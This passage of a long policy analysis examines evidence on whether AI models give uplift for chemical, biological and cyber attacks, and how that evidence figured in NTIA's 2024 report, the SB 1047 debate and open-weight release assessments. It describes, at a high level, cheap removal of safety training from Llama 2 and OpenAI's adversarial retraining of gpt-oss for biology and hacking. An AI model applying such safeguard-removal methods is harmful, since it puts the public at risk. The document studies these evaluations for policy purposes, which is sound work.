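This is a reasonable objection to writing a specific benchmark into a statute, which could soon be out of date. It is a weaker objection to a law that requires developers to test and disclose the results but leaves the choice of method open. The same uncertainty also makes it hard for a developer to show that its own release adds little risk.

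Meta's comment does not cite OpenAI's or RAND's trial. It borrows a method from Kapoor and colleagues but does not use their footnote on biology, so it is best classed as parallel use of the two trials. Other comments in the docket relied more openly on a lack of evidence. In a comment quoted by NTIA, the code-hosting company GitHub wrote that the available evidence of marginal risk "does not substantiate government restrictions".

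### NTIA's claim of no uplift

NTIA itself made the strongest claim that the risk was low. *Public Safety*, the chapter of its report on weapons and cyberattacks, described some experts' fear that untraceable copies of open models could enable CBRN activity. It then stated: "No current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift on these tasks" relative to information on the internet.

A claim this broad needs a study to support it, but the footnote contains only an exception: "One counterpoint is Google Alpha fold and predicting protein folding." AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, does not support the claim and might be a reason to doubt it.

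The chapter also contradicts the claim. A few paragraphs earlier, NTIA cited RAND in writing that it "remains unclear" how the CBRN information from open models compares with what people can get from closed models and search engines. If this was unclear, NTIA could not also know that no model offered uplift. It cited RAND again when it warned that previous evaluations might not cover all the available models.

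The evidence published by July 2024 fell short of the claim in several ways:

- OpenAI and RAND had tested at most three language models between them, all from 2023. "No current models" covers every model available a year later.
- Both trials concerned biology. Neither could support a statement about chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, and NTIA itself advised analysts to treat each of these separately.
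- Neither trial covered *biological design tools*, which are models trained on biological data to help design proteins or genetic sequences. NTIA warned that these could create new information, while language models mostly spread what is already available.

A defensible claim would have been narrower. Two small trials of 2023 language models had found no statistically significant gain over internet access alone on written biological tasks. Neither trial had ruled out a gain large enough to matter or tested an open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

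NTIA could have made the same recommendation without the stronger claim. Its conclusion does not repeat the claim and is based on a lack of sufficient evidence, which is compatible with "remains unclear". Immediately after the claim, NTIA warned that future models might pose risks, especially if developers trained them on confidential or carefully selected CBRN data. But the claim gave opponents of regulation an official statement to quote without the surrounding doubts. Lofgren cited the NTIA report that August in her letter against SB 1047.

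NTIA cited RAND's study directly in a chapter that informed its advice against restrictions. It cited the study mostly for what remained unknown, and did not cite RAND where it claimed that there was no uplift. The chapter is linked to OpenAI's study only through Kapoor and colleagues, whom NTIA cited on cybersecurity and who had cited OpenAI in their footnote on biology. There is therefore little sign that a developer's own low-risk finding shaped the chapter. RAND's outside study had a more visible role, and a cautious reading of it would have supported NTIA's uncertainty better than its reassurance.

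### The case for caution

NTIA repeatedly cited *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), in which Elizabeth Seger and colleagues focused on "forthcoming models" that might bring society into a zone of high risk before it had adequate defences. This was among the strongest arguments for caution, and low uplift from models already released does not rebut it.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security accepted the marginal-risk approach but warned that developers cannot control what happens to a model after release. In a passage quoted by NTIA, the center noted that less than a month after the release of Evo, a model trained on DNA sequences, someone had further trained it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The center concluded that a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous ability "is far from final" once the weights are public. The example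 involves no attack or attempted attack, but it shows why testing the original model may reveal little about later versions. Language models have the same problem. NTIA cited research in which stripping the safety training from a version of Llama 2 cost less than $200.

OpenAI told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were misusing GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It argued that this would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the models on their own hardware. OpenAI sells access to closed models, so it had a commercial interest in this argument, just as Meta had one in openness. Even so, the example shows a real difference between releasing a model's weights and keeping them closed. An uplift trial cannot measure this difference, because it does not test whether anyone could notice and stop the misuse.

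The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, focused on competition between states. It wrote that leading Chinese laboratories had used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama models to build models of similar performance. That could be a reason to restrict American releases, but it isn't evidence of whether the models help people make weapons. Meta cited foreign competition as a reason not to restrict releases, warning that if American companies had to hold back, developers in other countries would supply the world's open models.

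Commenters also disagreed about how soon open models would match closed ones. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated a gap of about a year and a half, and the company Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year. Stability AI, which releases open models, argued that the gap had shrunk from about 28 months to ten or fewer. Meta thought no general estimate was possible. NTIA called this gap the "policymaking runway", because tests of the best closed models could show what open models would soon be able to do. On these estimates, officials who found a dangerous ability in a closed model might have only six to 18 months to act before anyone could download an open model that had it.

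### Monitoring instead of restriction

NTIA had good reasons not to recommend restrictions in 2024. Outside researchers need access to weights for much of their safety work, so a ban would have prevented them from gathering some of the evidence the government lacked. NTIA also argued that restrictions could drive investment and talent abroad, and that they would achieve little if other countries kept releasing similar models. These drawbacks would have been immediate, while nobody had shown that existing open models gave attackers substantial help.

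The agency also proposed a way to revisit the decision. The government would collect evidence, compare it with thresholds chosen beforehand, and act if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the benefits. It would audit closed models as an early warning and keep a list of risks, including unlikely ones, each with its own indicators and possible responses, which could include restricting access to models.

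An appendix illustrates how this might work for weapons. Evaluators would ask how much expertise a person needs to make a weapon with a model's help, on a four-step scale from a specialised doctorate down to an average adult. They would also ask how hard the materials are to get, from a heavily regulated supplier down to a local shop. A grid matches each combination with possible responses. If someone with a specialised master's degree could make the weapon with materials from a supplier under no legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. If the person needed a doctorate and the supplier was heavily regulated, the government would do nothing.

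NTIA offered the grid only as an illustration. Its advantage is that it ties a decision to who could do harm and how, which a test score alone cannot do. But the appendix does not specify how confident evaluators must be before they place a model in one of the boxes. After a null result from a small trial, one official might conclude that a model did not help people with a master's degree, and another that it might help them. The grid would give the two officials different answers and no way to tell which of them was right.

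NTIA admitted two further weaknesses in its advice to wait. It wrote that the government lacked the means to track many of these risks and deal with them effectively. It also wrote that, without better research and monitoring, evidence justifying a restriction might arrive only after developers had released the dangerous models. Restrictions work best before an ability appears in an open model, so a late warning would be of limited use. The advice therefore depended on monitoring, and an advisory report could not supply the money or staff for it.

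President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, less than six months after NTIA published its advice. The AI Safety Institute, which NTIA had expected to test leading models before and after release, continued as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight releases, a position closer to the policy of promoting openness that NTIA had considered but not chosen. The plan gave the center a role in evaluating advanced models for national security risks, so part of the proposed evidence-gathering continued. But testing was only the first stage of NTIA's proposal, and keeping the center and giving it this role did not commit the government to thresholds at which it would reconsider restrictions.

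## The fight over California's SB 1047

Soon after NTIA advised monitoring open models and waiting, Lofgren cited that advice against SB 1047, a California bill that would have put legal duties on developers. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published an outline of the bill in September 2023 and introduced the full text the following February. The state Senate first passed it 32 to 1. The Assembly followed in August 2024, 49 to 15, as Wiener's office reported in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

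### What the final bill required

The final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) wrote in June that the main threshold was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any model that then existed.

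SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft, build in the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol that explained how they would test it. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill would have barred them from releasing the model if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general.

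The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The definition also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with little human supervision, and other harms of similar gravity. The bill would have let the attorney general seek a fine if a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The fine could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the first fine could have been as high as $10 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages.

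Wiener had softened the bill in mid-August. Nathan Calvin described the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill. Developers no longer had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, and they faced fines only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk of it. A duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety became a duty of "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law. Wiener also dropped a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning. The amendments also required developers to publish redacted versions of their protocols and audit reports. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* linked the changes to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

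The final text also did not count harm as critical if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Calvin explained that piecing together obscure virology papers to make a weapon would still count, because an ordinary person could not do that. The January 2024 trials would therefore have been an awkward defence, because a small gain for a trained biologist does not establish that an untrained person could have found the same material alone. The exemption did not cover information available only from other covered models, so a developer could not invoke it by pointing to an equally capable rival, which is the usual argument in assurances about open-weight models.

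### Lofgren's evidence and where it went

Of the documents against the bill, Lofgren's letter of 7 August, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, has the clearest connection to low-risk findings. In it, Lofgren draws directly on the paper by Kapoor and colleagues and the NTIA report, and through them on the OpenAI and RAND trials.

Her sentence about "little scientific evidence" applied the paper by Kapoor and colleagues, which was about open models, to advanced models in general. Her sentence was also about evidence of harm, which will always be scarce for an event that has never happened, whereas the bill was about risk.

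Lofgren used NTIA's report for a different purpose. She wrote that the dangers of releasing powerful open models perhaps justified the bill's precautions, "But current evidence suggests otherwise." She then reported NTIA's advice accurately, but NTIA had called the evidence inconclusive, which is a weaker claim than saying it points the other way. SB 1047 also required audits and disclosure, both of which NTIA had favoured. The report therefore supported Lofgren's worry about open releases but also gave some support to other parts of the bill. She did not repeat NTIA's unsupported statement that no current model offered uplift, although it would have helped her argument more than anything she cited.

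Other opponents then cited Lofgren. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and pointed to Lofgren's concerns, in a statement that Longterm Wiki reproduces. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) cited Lofgren's letter and a statement by Representative Ro Khanna when it told Newsom that it shared their worries about the bill's "vast scope". OpenAI also cited the letter, which relied on a chain of citations leading back to the company's own January study, but quoted only Lofgren's remarks on California's economy. None of the three mentioned her evidence on weapons, so the trials had no visible part in the argument by this stage.

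### Cost, liability and open source

Most of the opposition concerned the bill's effects on people who build and use models. In June 2024 the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) and a group of mostly free-market organisations and individuals told legislators that the bill would expose developers to liability for actions beyond their control, drive start-ups out of the state and gradually phase out open-source AI near the frontier. They objected most to a provision that they read as requiring developers to guarantee against misuse before they began training a model. The Assembly committee proposed deleting that provision the same month, and the final bill did not contain it.

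Mozilla (2024), the developer of the Firefox browser, wrote on 8 August with EleutherAI and Hugging Face, two organisations that build and share open models. They wanted changes to the bill but did not call for its defeat. They argued that the developer of a general-purpose model cannot promise that nobody will misuse it, just as the maker of a word processor cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The comparison is fair for ordinary crime but less convincing for mass-casualty weapons, because almost anyone can write a ransom note without help.

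Mozilla and its partners also asked the state to revise its thresholds as AI "proves not to cause 'critical harms'". They had no such proof, but if tests repeatedly found low uplift, relaxing a duty to test would be a sensible use of those findings.

According to CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce's news service, Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned in an op-ed that restrictions on open-source development would be a "death knell" for academic AI, because students need models they can study. In the passages CalChamber reported, she did not address how dangerous such models might be.

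On 6 September, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom for a veto on behalf of a coalition of business groups. The coalition objected that a developer could be liable after someone else fine-tuned its model on CBRN data that the developer had never used. This objection to liability has some force, although the final bill exempted harms that the developer's own model had not materially enabled. The possibility of such fine-tuning is also a reason to distrust a developer's own reassuring tests of an open model.

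Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, did not cite a low-uplift finding against SB 1047, although one would have supported its argument. In its letter of 2 August, the firm argued that the bill violated the US Constitution, because courts can strike down a state law whose burden on interstate commerce exceeds its local benefits. The firm therefore had to show that the benefits were small. It called them "essentially nil" because federal law already forbids people to make weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks. But those laws punish attackers and give developers little reason to find out whether their models would help one, which was the main purpose of the bill's testing duty.

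The firm also miscounted the models that the bill would cover. It noted that at least three existing models exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations, but that threshold applied to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. Its claim about the "kill switch" was better supported. In the Assembly committee's June summary, the bill's definition of a full shutdown included covered models without limiting them to those the developer controlled. The final text added that limit.

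### Who should regulate

OpenAI, which had run the best-known uplift study, opposed the bill without mentioning the study. In a letter of 21 August, OpenAI (2024) argued that federal agencies with the relevant expertise should manage CBRN risks because these risks affect national security. It also argued that state regulators would compete for the same scarce specialists and that differing state laws would slow innovation. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote that OpenAI supported the bill's aim of ensuring that developers build and deploy frontier systems safely.

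This argument does not require the risk to be low. If anything, it is stronger when the risk is high, because a trivial danger would be unlikely to need the National Security Council's involvement. If OpenAI had wanted to persuade California that its models were harmless, it could have quoted "at most a mild uplift" from its own website. The letter does not indicate whether OpenAI left the study out because it thought the result too uncertain or because it had a different argument to make.

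Congress had not passed the kind of law OpenAI preferred, as Wiener stressed in his reply to Lofgren. Sunny Gandhi answered the members of Congress in *Setting the Record Straight* on behalf of Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill. He pointed out that Congress could override a state law at any time by passing its own. The federalism argument was therefore a stronger case for a future national law than for having no law in the meantime.

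### "Still in their infancy"

When opponents wrote about evidence, they more often complained that nobody could measure the risk than claimed that anyone had measured it and found it low. In June Rob Sherman, a policy executive at Meta, told Wiener that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the safety testing the bill required, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. But Meta had already tested whether Llama 2 could help with CBRN weapons, as it told NTIA in March, so the lack of an agreed benchmark had not stopped it from testing.

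Eight of California's Democratic members of Congress, led by Lofgren, wrote to Newsom on 15 August. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) quotes passages from their letter. The members described methods for understanding and reducing AI risks as "still in their infancy". They said the bill prioritised extreme misuse and hypothetical dangers over familiar ones such as deepfakes, and saw "very little public safety benefit" in it. The quoted passages name no study. One of them, on open source and the difficulty of certifying outcomes without undermining users' privacy, closely follows the wording of Mozilla's letter a week earlier. The coalition that wrote to Newsom on 27 August then quoted the members' version.

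Four days after the members' letter, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the speaker of the Assembly that there was "a lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law. They cited research on disagreements within the field of AI safety and a paper arguing that apparent sudden jumps in language models' abilities resulted from how researchers measured them. That paper is relevant to predictions about future models, but it did not test whether a model helps anyone make a weapon. Lofgren and Eshoo cited no uplift study in their footnotes.

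Lofgren and Eshoo made two practical arguments on weapons. They wanted federal rules on the physical tools that an attacker needs, and they argued that a Californian law could not stop someone from releasing a dangerous derivative in another state. Controls on equipment are a good idea because they would help whatever AI can do, but they are no substitute for knowing what a model can do. On the second point, Wiener had already written that the bill's duties applied to anyone doing business in California, wherever they built the model. A developer with no business there would still have been exempt.

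The SIIA (2024), a software industry association, joined the Consumer Technology Association on 30 August in asking for a veto. They wrote that the bill assumed there were standards for measuring the risk of misuse, which was "simply not the case".

The bill was open to a serious objection. After a disaster, a court would have no agreed benchmark for deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care, so a company could do its honest best and still lose. That would be unfair at any level of risk, and it was a good reason to narrow or clarify the liability provisions. But it does not show that the risk is small. Tests that are too crude to identify a dangerous model are also too crude to show that a model is safe, so opponents could not consistently rely on both the immaturity of the science and its reassuring results. Lofgren's first letter came close to doing so, making the two arguments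 in neighbouring paragraphs.

Two groups went further and dismissed the danger itself. The California Chamber of Commerce wrote of threats that "in no way appear to be imminent" and cited no research. The coalition of 27 August called the harms the bill targeted "theoretical" in its joint veto letter, also published as the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024). It cited the research on independent learning and the fact that nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. But the bill was intended to prevent a first catastrophe, and by the committee's account no model above its main threshold had yet been built, so earlier examples could hardly be expected.

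The opposition documents compare as follows. Where only extracts of a text are quoted, the classification applies to those extracts.

| Document, all 2024 | Main grounds | Use of low-risk findings |
|---|---|---|
| International Center for Law & Economics, June | Liability, cost, open source | Parallel |
| Meta's letter in the Washington Examiner, June | No benchmarks, open source | Parallel |
| Andreessen Horowitz, 2 August | Cost, vagueness, the Constitution | Parallel |
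| Lofgren's letter from the House Science Committee Democrats, 7 August | Immature science, open source, economy | Direct (Kapoor and colleagues, NTIA); indirect (OpenAI and RAND trials) |
| Mozilla, 8 August | Open source, vague duties | Parallel |
| Li's op-ed in CalChamber, August | Open source, universities | Parallel |
| Eight members' letter in Roll Call, 15 August | Immature science, open source, economy | Parallel |
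| Pelosi's statement in Longterm Wiki, August | Relies on colleagues' concerns | Indirect, through Lofgren |
| Lofgren and Eshoo, 19 August | Immature science, open source, federal role | Parallel |
| OpenAI, 21 August | Federal role, economy | Indirect in form only; cites Lofgren on the economy |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 22 August | Duplication of federal work, open source | Indirect in form only; cites Lofgren on the bill's scope |
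| Joint veto letter from the R Street Institute, 27 August | Regulates development, not misuse; cost | Direct, but not of an uplift finding |
| SIIA, 30 August | No standards, liability, federal role | Parallel |
| California Chamber of Commerce, 6 September | Liability, cost, open source | Parallel |

None of these texts mentions the OpenAI or RAND trial, and no developer cites a test of its own model as a reason to reject the bill. Lofgren's footnote to Kapoor and colleagues supports one sentence, and her arguments about standards, open-source developers and the Californian economy do not depend on it. Reassuring studies may still have made it easier to call the danger hypothetical, but the documents cannot confirm this, and opponents had ample other reasons to fight the bill.

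Low-risk findings, such as evidence that GPT-4 gave attackers little help, also did little to contradict what the bill's supporters believed. The Assembly committee, whose analysis strongly favoured SB 1047, asked whether GPT-4 could cause a critical harm and answered, "Possible, but unlikely." It acknowledged that models at the bill's threshold might prove "completely harmless", in which case the state should raise the threshold. To undermine the bill, opponents needed evidence about models with ten times GPT-4's computing power, which nobody had.

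### The supporters' replies

In his 11 August reply to Lofgren, Wiener (2024) wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves identified CBRN capabilities as a potential threat from their models, OpenAI in its 2023 report on GPT-4 and Anthropic in its chief executive's testimony to the US Senate that year. He also cited recent press reports in which national security experts described models as fast approaching a dangerous level of ability in biology. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected models to be able to create novel pathogens soon.

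This was good evidence that the bill's concerns were plausible, since companies do not usually warn the Senate about dangers in their own products without reason. It was weaker evidence of how much help a model gave, because neither a company's list of threats nor an expert's forecast measures that. Wiener did not mention OpenAI's later study or RAND's, and he did not respond to Lofgren's citation of Kapoor and colleagues. The two politicians cited different documents, and neither discussed the experiments that had compared people with and without a model.

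Supporters of the bill could also stretch evidence. Gandhi made the bolder claim that AI systems had "already provided practical assistance with acquiring biological weapons" and that critical harms were therefore no longer purely hypothetical. But his sentence includes no baseline, and a search engine can also provide practical assistance.

The bill's supporters had a better argument in the companies' own promises. Developers had told the White House in 2023, and governments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, that they would test their most powerful models for dangerous abilities. Wiener said the core of SB 1047 was a requirement to carry out those tests, and Gandhi made the same point to the members of Congress. This argument effectively answers the claim that the tests are impossible. It also makes findings of low uplift largely irrelevant, because a company that has agreed to test future models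 has accepted that a reassuring result for one model may not hold for the next.

OpenAI also cited the White House commitments, but as a sign that federal efforts were already under way. The disagreement was over enforcement, and Wiener's description of the requirements as "modest and straightforward" left out a lot on that point. Besides testing, the bill required audits, barred releases that posed an unreasonable risk and exposed companies to large fines. A developer could sincerely intend to keep its promise and still not want a prosecutor to judge whether it had. Bengio and colleagues nevertheless called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation in their letter of support, and the Assembly committee used the same phrase about the bill's risk assessments.

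Wiener also rejected the advice to wait for agreed standards. The bill required developers to consider industry best practice and federal guidance, which would both change over time, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology had published a detailed draft on dangerous misuse that July. He wrote that legislators would never pass anything if they insisted on complete clarity first. He was right that a flexible duty can operate before the science is finished. But Mozilla and Andreessen Horowitz disliked this flexibility, because a duty that changes with best practice is hard to plan for.

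### Newsom's veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) mentioned no uplift study and did not call the risk low. "To those who say there's no problem here to solve," he wrote, "I disagree." He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences. He also accepted that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress failed to act, which went against OpenAI's main argument.

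Newsom objected chiefly to how the bill selected models. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive ones could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous or more so. Three weeks earlier, the California Chamber of Commerce had similarly complained that the bill equated size with risk. The argument works only if AI is dangerous, including in models that Wiener's bill did not cover. On its own, it supports a wider law or a better threshold.

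The bill would only partly have met Newsom's objection. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the computing-power threshold for a "covered" model, taking account of the scientific literature. But the agency could not have removed the $100 million cost requirement, so a cheap model trained from scratch would have remained outside the law however dangerous it was. The gap was real, but a law that covers the most capable general models and misses some specialised ones is not obviously worse than one that covers neither.

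He also objected that the bill took no account of whether someone used a model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Regulating by use is sensible for AI that screens job applicants or controls a power station, but it is less suited to weapons, where the concern is a private user who will not declare a high-risk purpose. Like nearly everyone who had asked for a veto, he worried about "curtailing the very innovation" that benefits the public.

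Near the end of the message, Newsom refused to accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, and he wrote that any Californian approach must rest on evidence and science. Lofgren's position was similar. She had written that she supported AI governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and Newsom used exactly the same phrase to describe federal work on AI guidance. Her letter, or a text that drew on it, may well have reached the people who drafted his message. They seem to have taken a standard of proof from it, but the message does not mention the finding she cited in support.

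A trajectory analysis would measure how abilities change between model generations. By Newsom's standard, therefore, a single low-uplift study could not justify permanent inaction, just as in his view it could not justify the bill. SB 1047 would have produced some of the evidence he wanted by making developers record their tests, submit to audits and publish redacted reports. Lofgren and Eshoo, while urging the Assembly to reject the bill, had praised its public reporting rules because they would improve transparency about frontier systems and their "true risks". The veto rejected the whole bill, though Newsom could have asked the legislature for one that kept those duties and dropped the liability provisions.

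Senator Scott Wiener complained that the veto left companies with "no binding restrictions" from US policymakers, according to Roll Call. Newsom convened a working group to carry out the analysis he had called for. Wiener's office lists the group's leaders as Li, who had opposed the bill; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group published its final report in June 2025, while Wiener was pursuing a successor bill, SB 53, to turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law.

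## Open-weight releases from Llama 3.1 to Beam

In July 2024, while California's legislature was considering SB 1047, Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 and published two uplift trials of it. The trials compared people who had the model with people who had only the internet. Developers of open-weight models have kept publishing assurances, but by 2026 Meta and the start-up Reflection AI were mainly comparing their models with other models that anyone could already download.

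### Llama 3.1 against the internet

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, describes both trials. In the cyberattack trial, 62 internal volunteers, half of them experts, attempted a simulated hacking challenge with only the internet, then a different challenge of similar difficulty with both the internet and Llama 3 405B, the largest model. Meta compared how many phases of the attack they completed and found "insignificant uplift" for both experts and novices.

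All participants used the model only in the second challenge, so the comparison mixes its effect with anything else that changed between the two challenges. Practice would make the model look more useful than it was, while tiredness or a slightly harder second challenge would make it look less useful. A separate control group would have avoided this problem, and Meta's trial on chemical and biological weapons had one.

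In that trial, teams of two had six hours to write a fictitious plan for an attack. Some teams had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience. The control teams used the internet. The rest also had Llama 3, with web search, tools for running code and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. This setup imitated a well-equipped attacker better than OpenAI's January 2024 study, in which GPT-4 had no such tools. Specialists scored the plans, and Meta found no significant uplift from Llama 3. After discussing the results with experts, the company concluded that there was a "low risk" that releasing the models would increase the danger of chemical or biological attacks.

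The paper does not report the number of teams, their scores or any confidence intervals for this trial. It mentions a power analysis that found the sample large enough, but omits the size of effect that the sample could detect. Readers therefore cannot work out an upper limit on the uplift, though they can for RAND's 12 teams. Meta added that the result held when it analysed each model and each type of weapon separately, but each of these comparisons used only some of the teams and so was more likely to miss a real effect.

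The Center for AI Policy soon objected that Meta seemed to have tested Llama 3.1 only with its safety training intact, calling this "a closed-source safety test on an open-source AI system". The paper's account of the weapons trial does not specify which version the teams used or how often it refused to answer. The objection is therefore an inference, but a fair one, since Meta would have had good reason to mention removing the refusals if it had done so.

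The center credited Meta for testing voluntarily, but argued that the gap in the tests was a reason for Congress to set minimum safety standards. Opponents of regulation usually cite a reassuring finding as a reason against such standards. The center's own model bill would have required registration and basic benchmark tests for Llama 3.1, but not a full licence.

### Code World Model against other open models

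Meta has since adopted a Frontier AI Framework, its own policy on catastrophic risk. The framework describes outcomes the company wants to prevent, such as an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network or the spread of medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) applies the framework to an open-weight model for programming. This time Meta ran no human trial and instead used benchmarks to compare Code World Model with three other open models: Qwen3-Coder from the Chinese company Alibaba, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick. On three biology tests written by SecureBio, Code World Model came last of the four and scored about as well as human experts. It solved 10 of 40 professional-level hacking puzzles, while the others solved between 7 and 11. Meta concluded that the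 model posed no frontier risks beyond those already present in "the current AI ecosystem", and rated it "moderate" under the framework.

The benchmarks support the claim about added risk better than they support the rating, because Meta's framework describes real-world outcomes rather than how a model ranks against other models. Code World Model's scores were still modest enough to make the rating plausible.

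Meta did not test a version retrained for harm, though it said it intended to explore such tests in future. It assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. This assumption is weak for a downloadable model, because one expert can remove the safeguards and share the result with non-experts. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) had already pointed out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that "uncensored" versions of many open models were publicly available.

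### gpt-oss after retraining for harm

Wallace and colleagues carried out their study at OpenAI to help the company decide whether to release gpt-oss in August 2025. Developers of earlier open models had estimated the potential for harm from how often the released model refused unsafe requests, but a determined attacker can change the model after release. The researchers therefore acted as an attacker with technical skill, specialised data and a computing budget of more than a million dollars. They retrained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, to comply with dangerous requests and be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. They kept the altered versions private.

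The altered biology model answered written questions well, including those about the stages of creating a biological threat, but was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests. Extra training in hacking made little difference. None of the models, including o3, could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints.

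OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the capability threshold at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal Safety Advisory Group reached the same verdict on the altered gpt-oss. No novices took part in the testing, so the verdict depends on a judgement about what benchmark scores imply for people. The threshold was also no longer remote, because OpenAI had treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology the month before.

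OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would go beyond what open models could already do in biology. At first it compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese model. On tests run with SecureBio, the altered gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher on average, even when the DeepSeek model could browse the web. Partway through the work, two more Chinese models, Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. The SecureBio scores for gpt-oss had not changed, but OpenAI was now comparing them with a higher baseline, and it concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art.

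The set-up favored gpt-oss, since OpenAI did not retrain the rival models and ran most of them without web browsing. If rivals could nearly match it under those conditions, the claim that it added little is more credible. But the set-up also means nobody had measured how dangerous those rivals could become if an attacker retrained them and gave them web browsing.

The altered gpt-oss was still the most capable open model overall, and it was significantly better than the others on a new test of laboratory troubleshooting. Wallace and colleagues wrote that the release "may contribute a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities". In the model card, OpenAI concluded that the release would not significantly advance the frontier. The two statements are compatible, but a legislator who read only the card could miss the possible small increase.

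OpenAI asked three outside parties to review the method: SecureBio, the AI evaluation group METR, and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They received an early draft and some unpublished details, and had a one-hour session with the researchers. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked highly urgent. For example, it added training data on protocol errors and a new test based on protocols that were not online. It declined to give the model several attempts at every test and keep the best, because it expected little gain. The card does not report whether the reviewers thought gpt-oss was safe to release, so their involvement supports the method more than the decision to release the model.

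OpenAI's case for release had an absolute part (the altered model was below High) and a relative part (similar models were already public). It is the most convincing of the assurances given for these releases because OpenAI tested something close to what a capable attacker could build. But Wallace and colleagues listed reasons they might have underestimated the model: their training data was limited, they gave the model only simple tools, and an attacker might restore biological knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. They also warned that small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

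### Beam and the trial of 20 novices

Marshall reported in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (2026) that Reflection AI released the weights of Beam, its first open model, on 16 October 2026. In the safety assessment behind the release, published in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company rated Beam "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It defines a Limited model as one that does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders, or materially expand the threats "relative to comparable open-weight models".

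Reflection AI compared Beam with 12 other open models on biology. Beam came eighth on two tests of general biological knowledge, tied for third on virology and came first, by a fraction of a point, on knowledge of dangerous human pathogens. It came eleventh on two tests of using software tools to work on DNA designs. It refused about 65 percent of high-risk requests, the second-highest rate. These results place Beam within the range of existing open models, though near the top on the subjects most relevant to biological weapons.

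Reflection AI also ran a human trial with people who had no scientific or technical education. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open model. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, using only their assigned model. Nobody did any laboratory work. An expert marked each plan against 14 weighted criteria, and the final score also depended on how far the plan got through the necessary sequence of stages.

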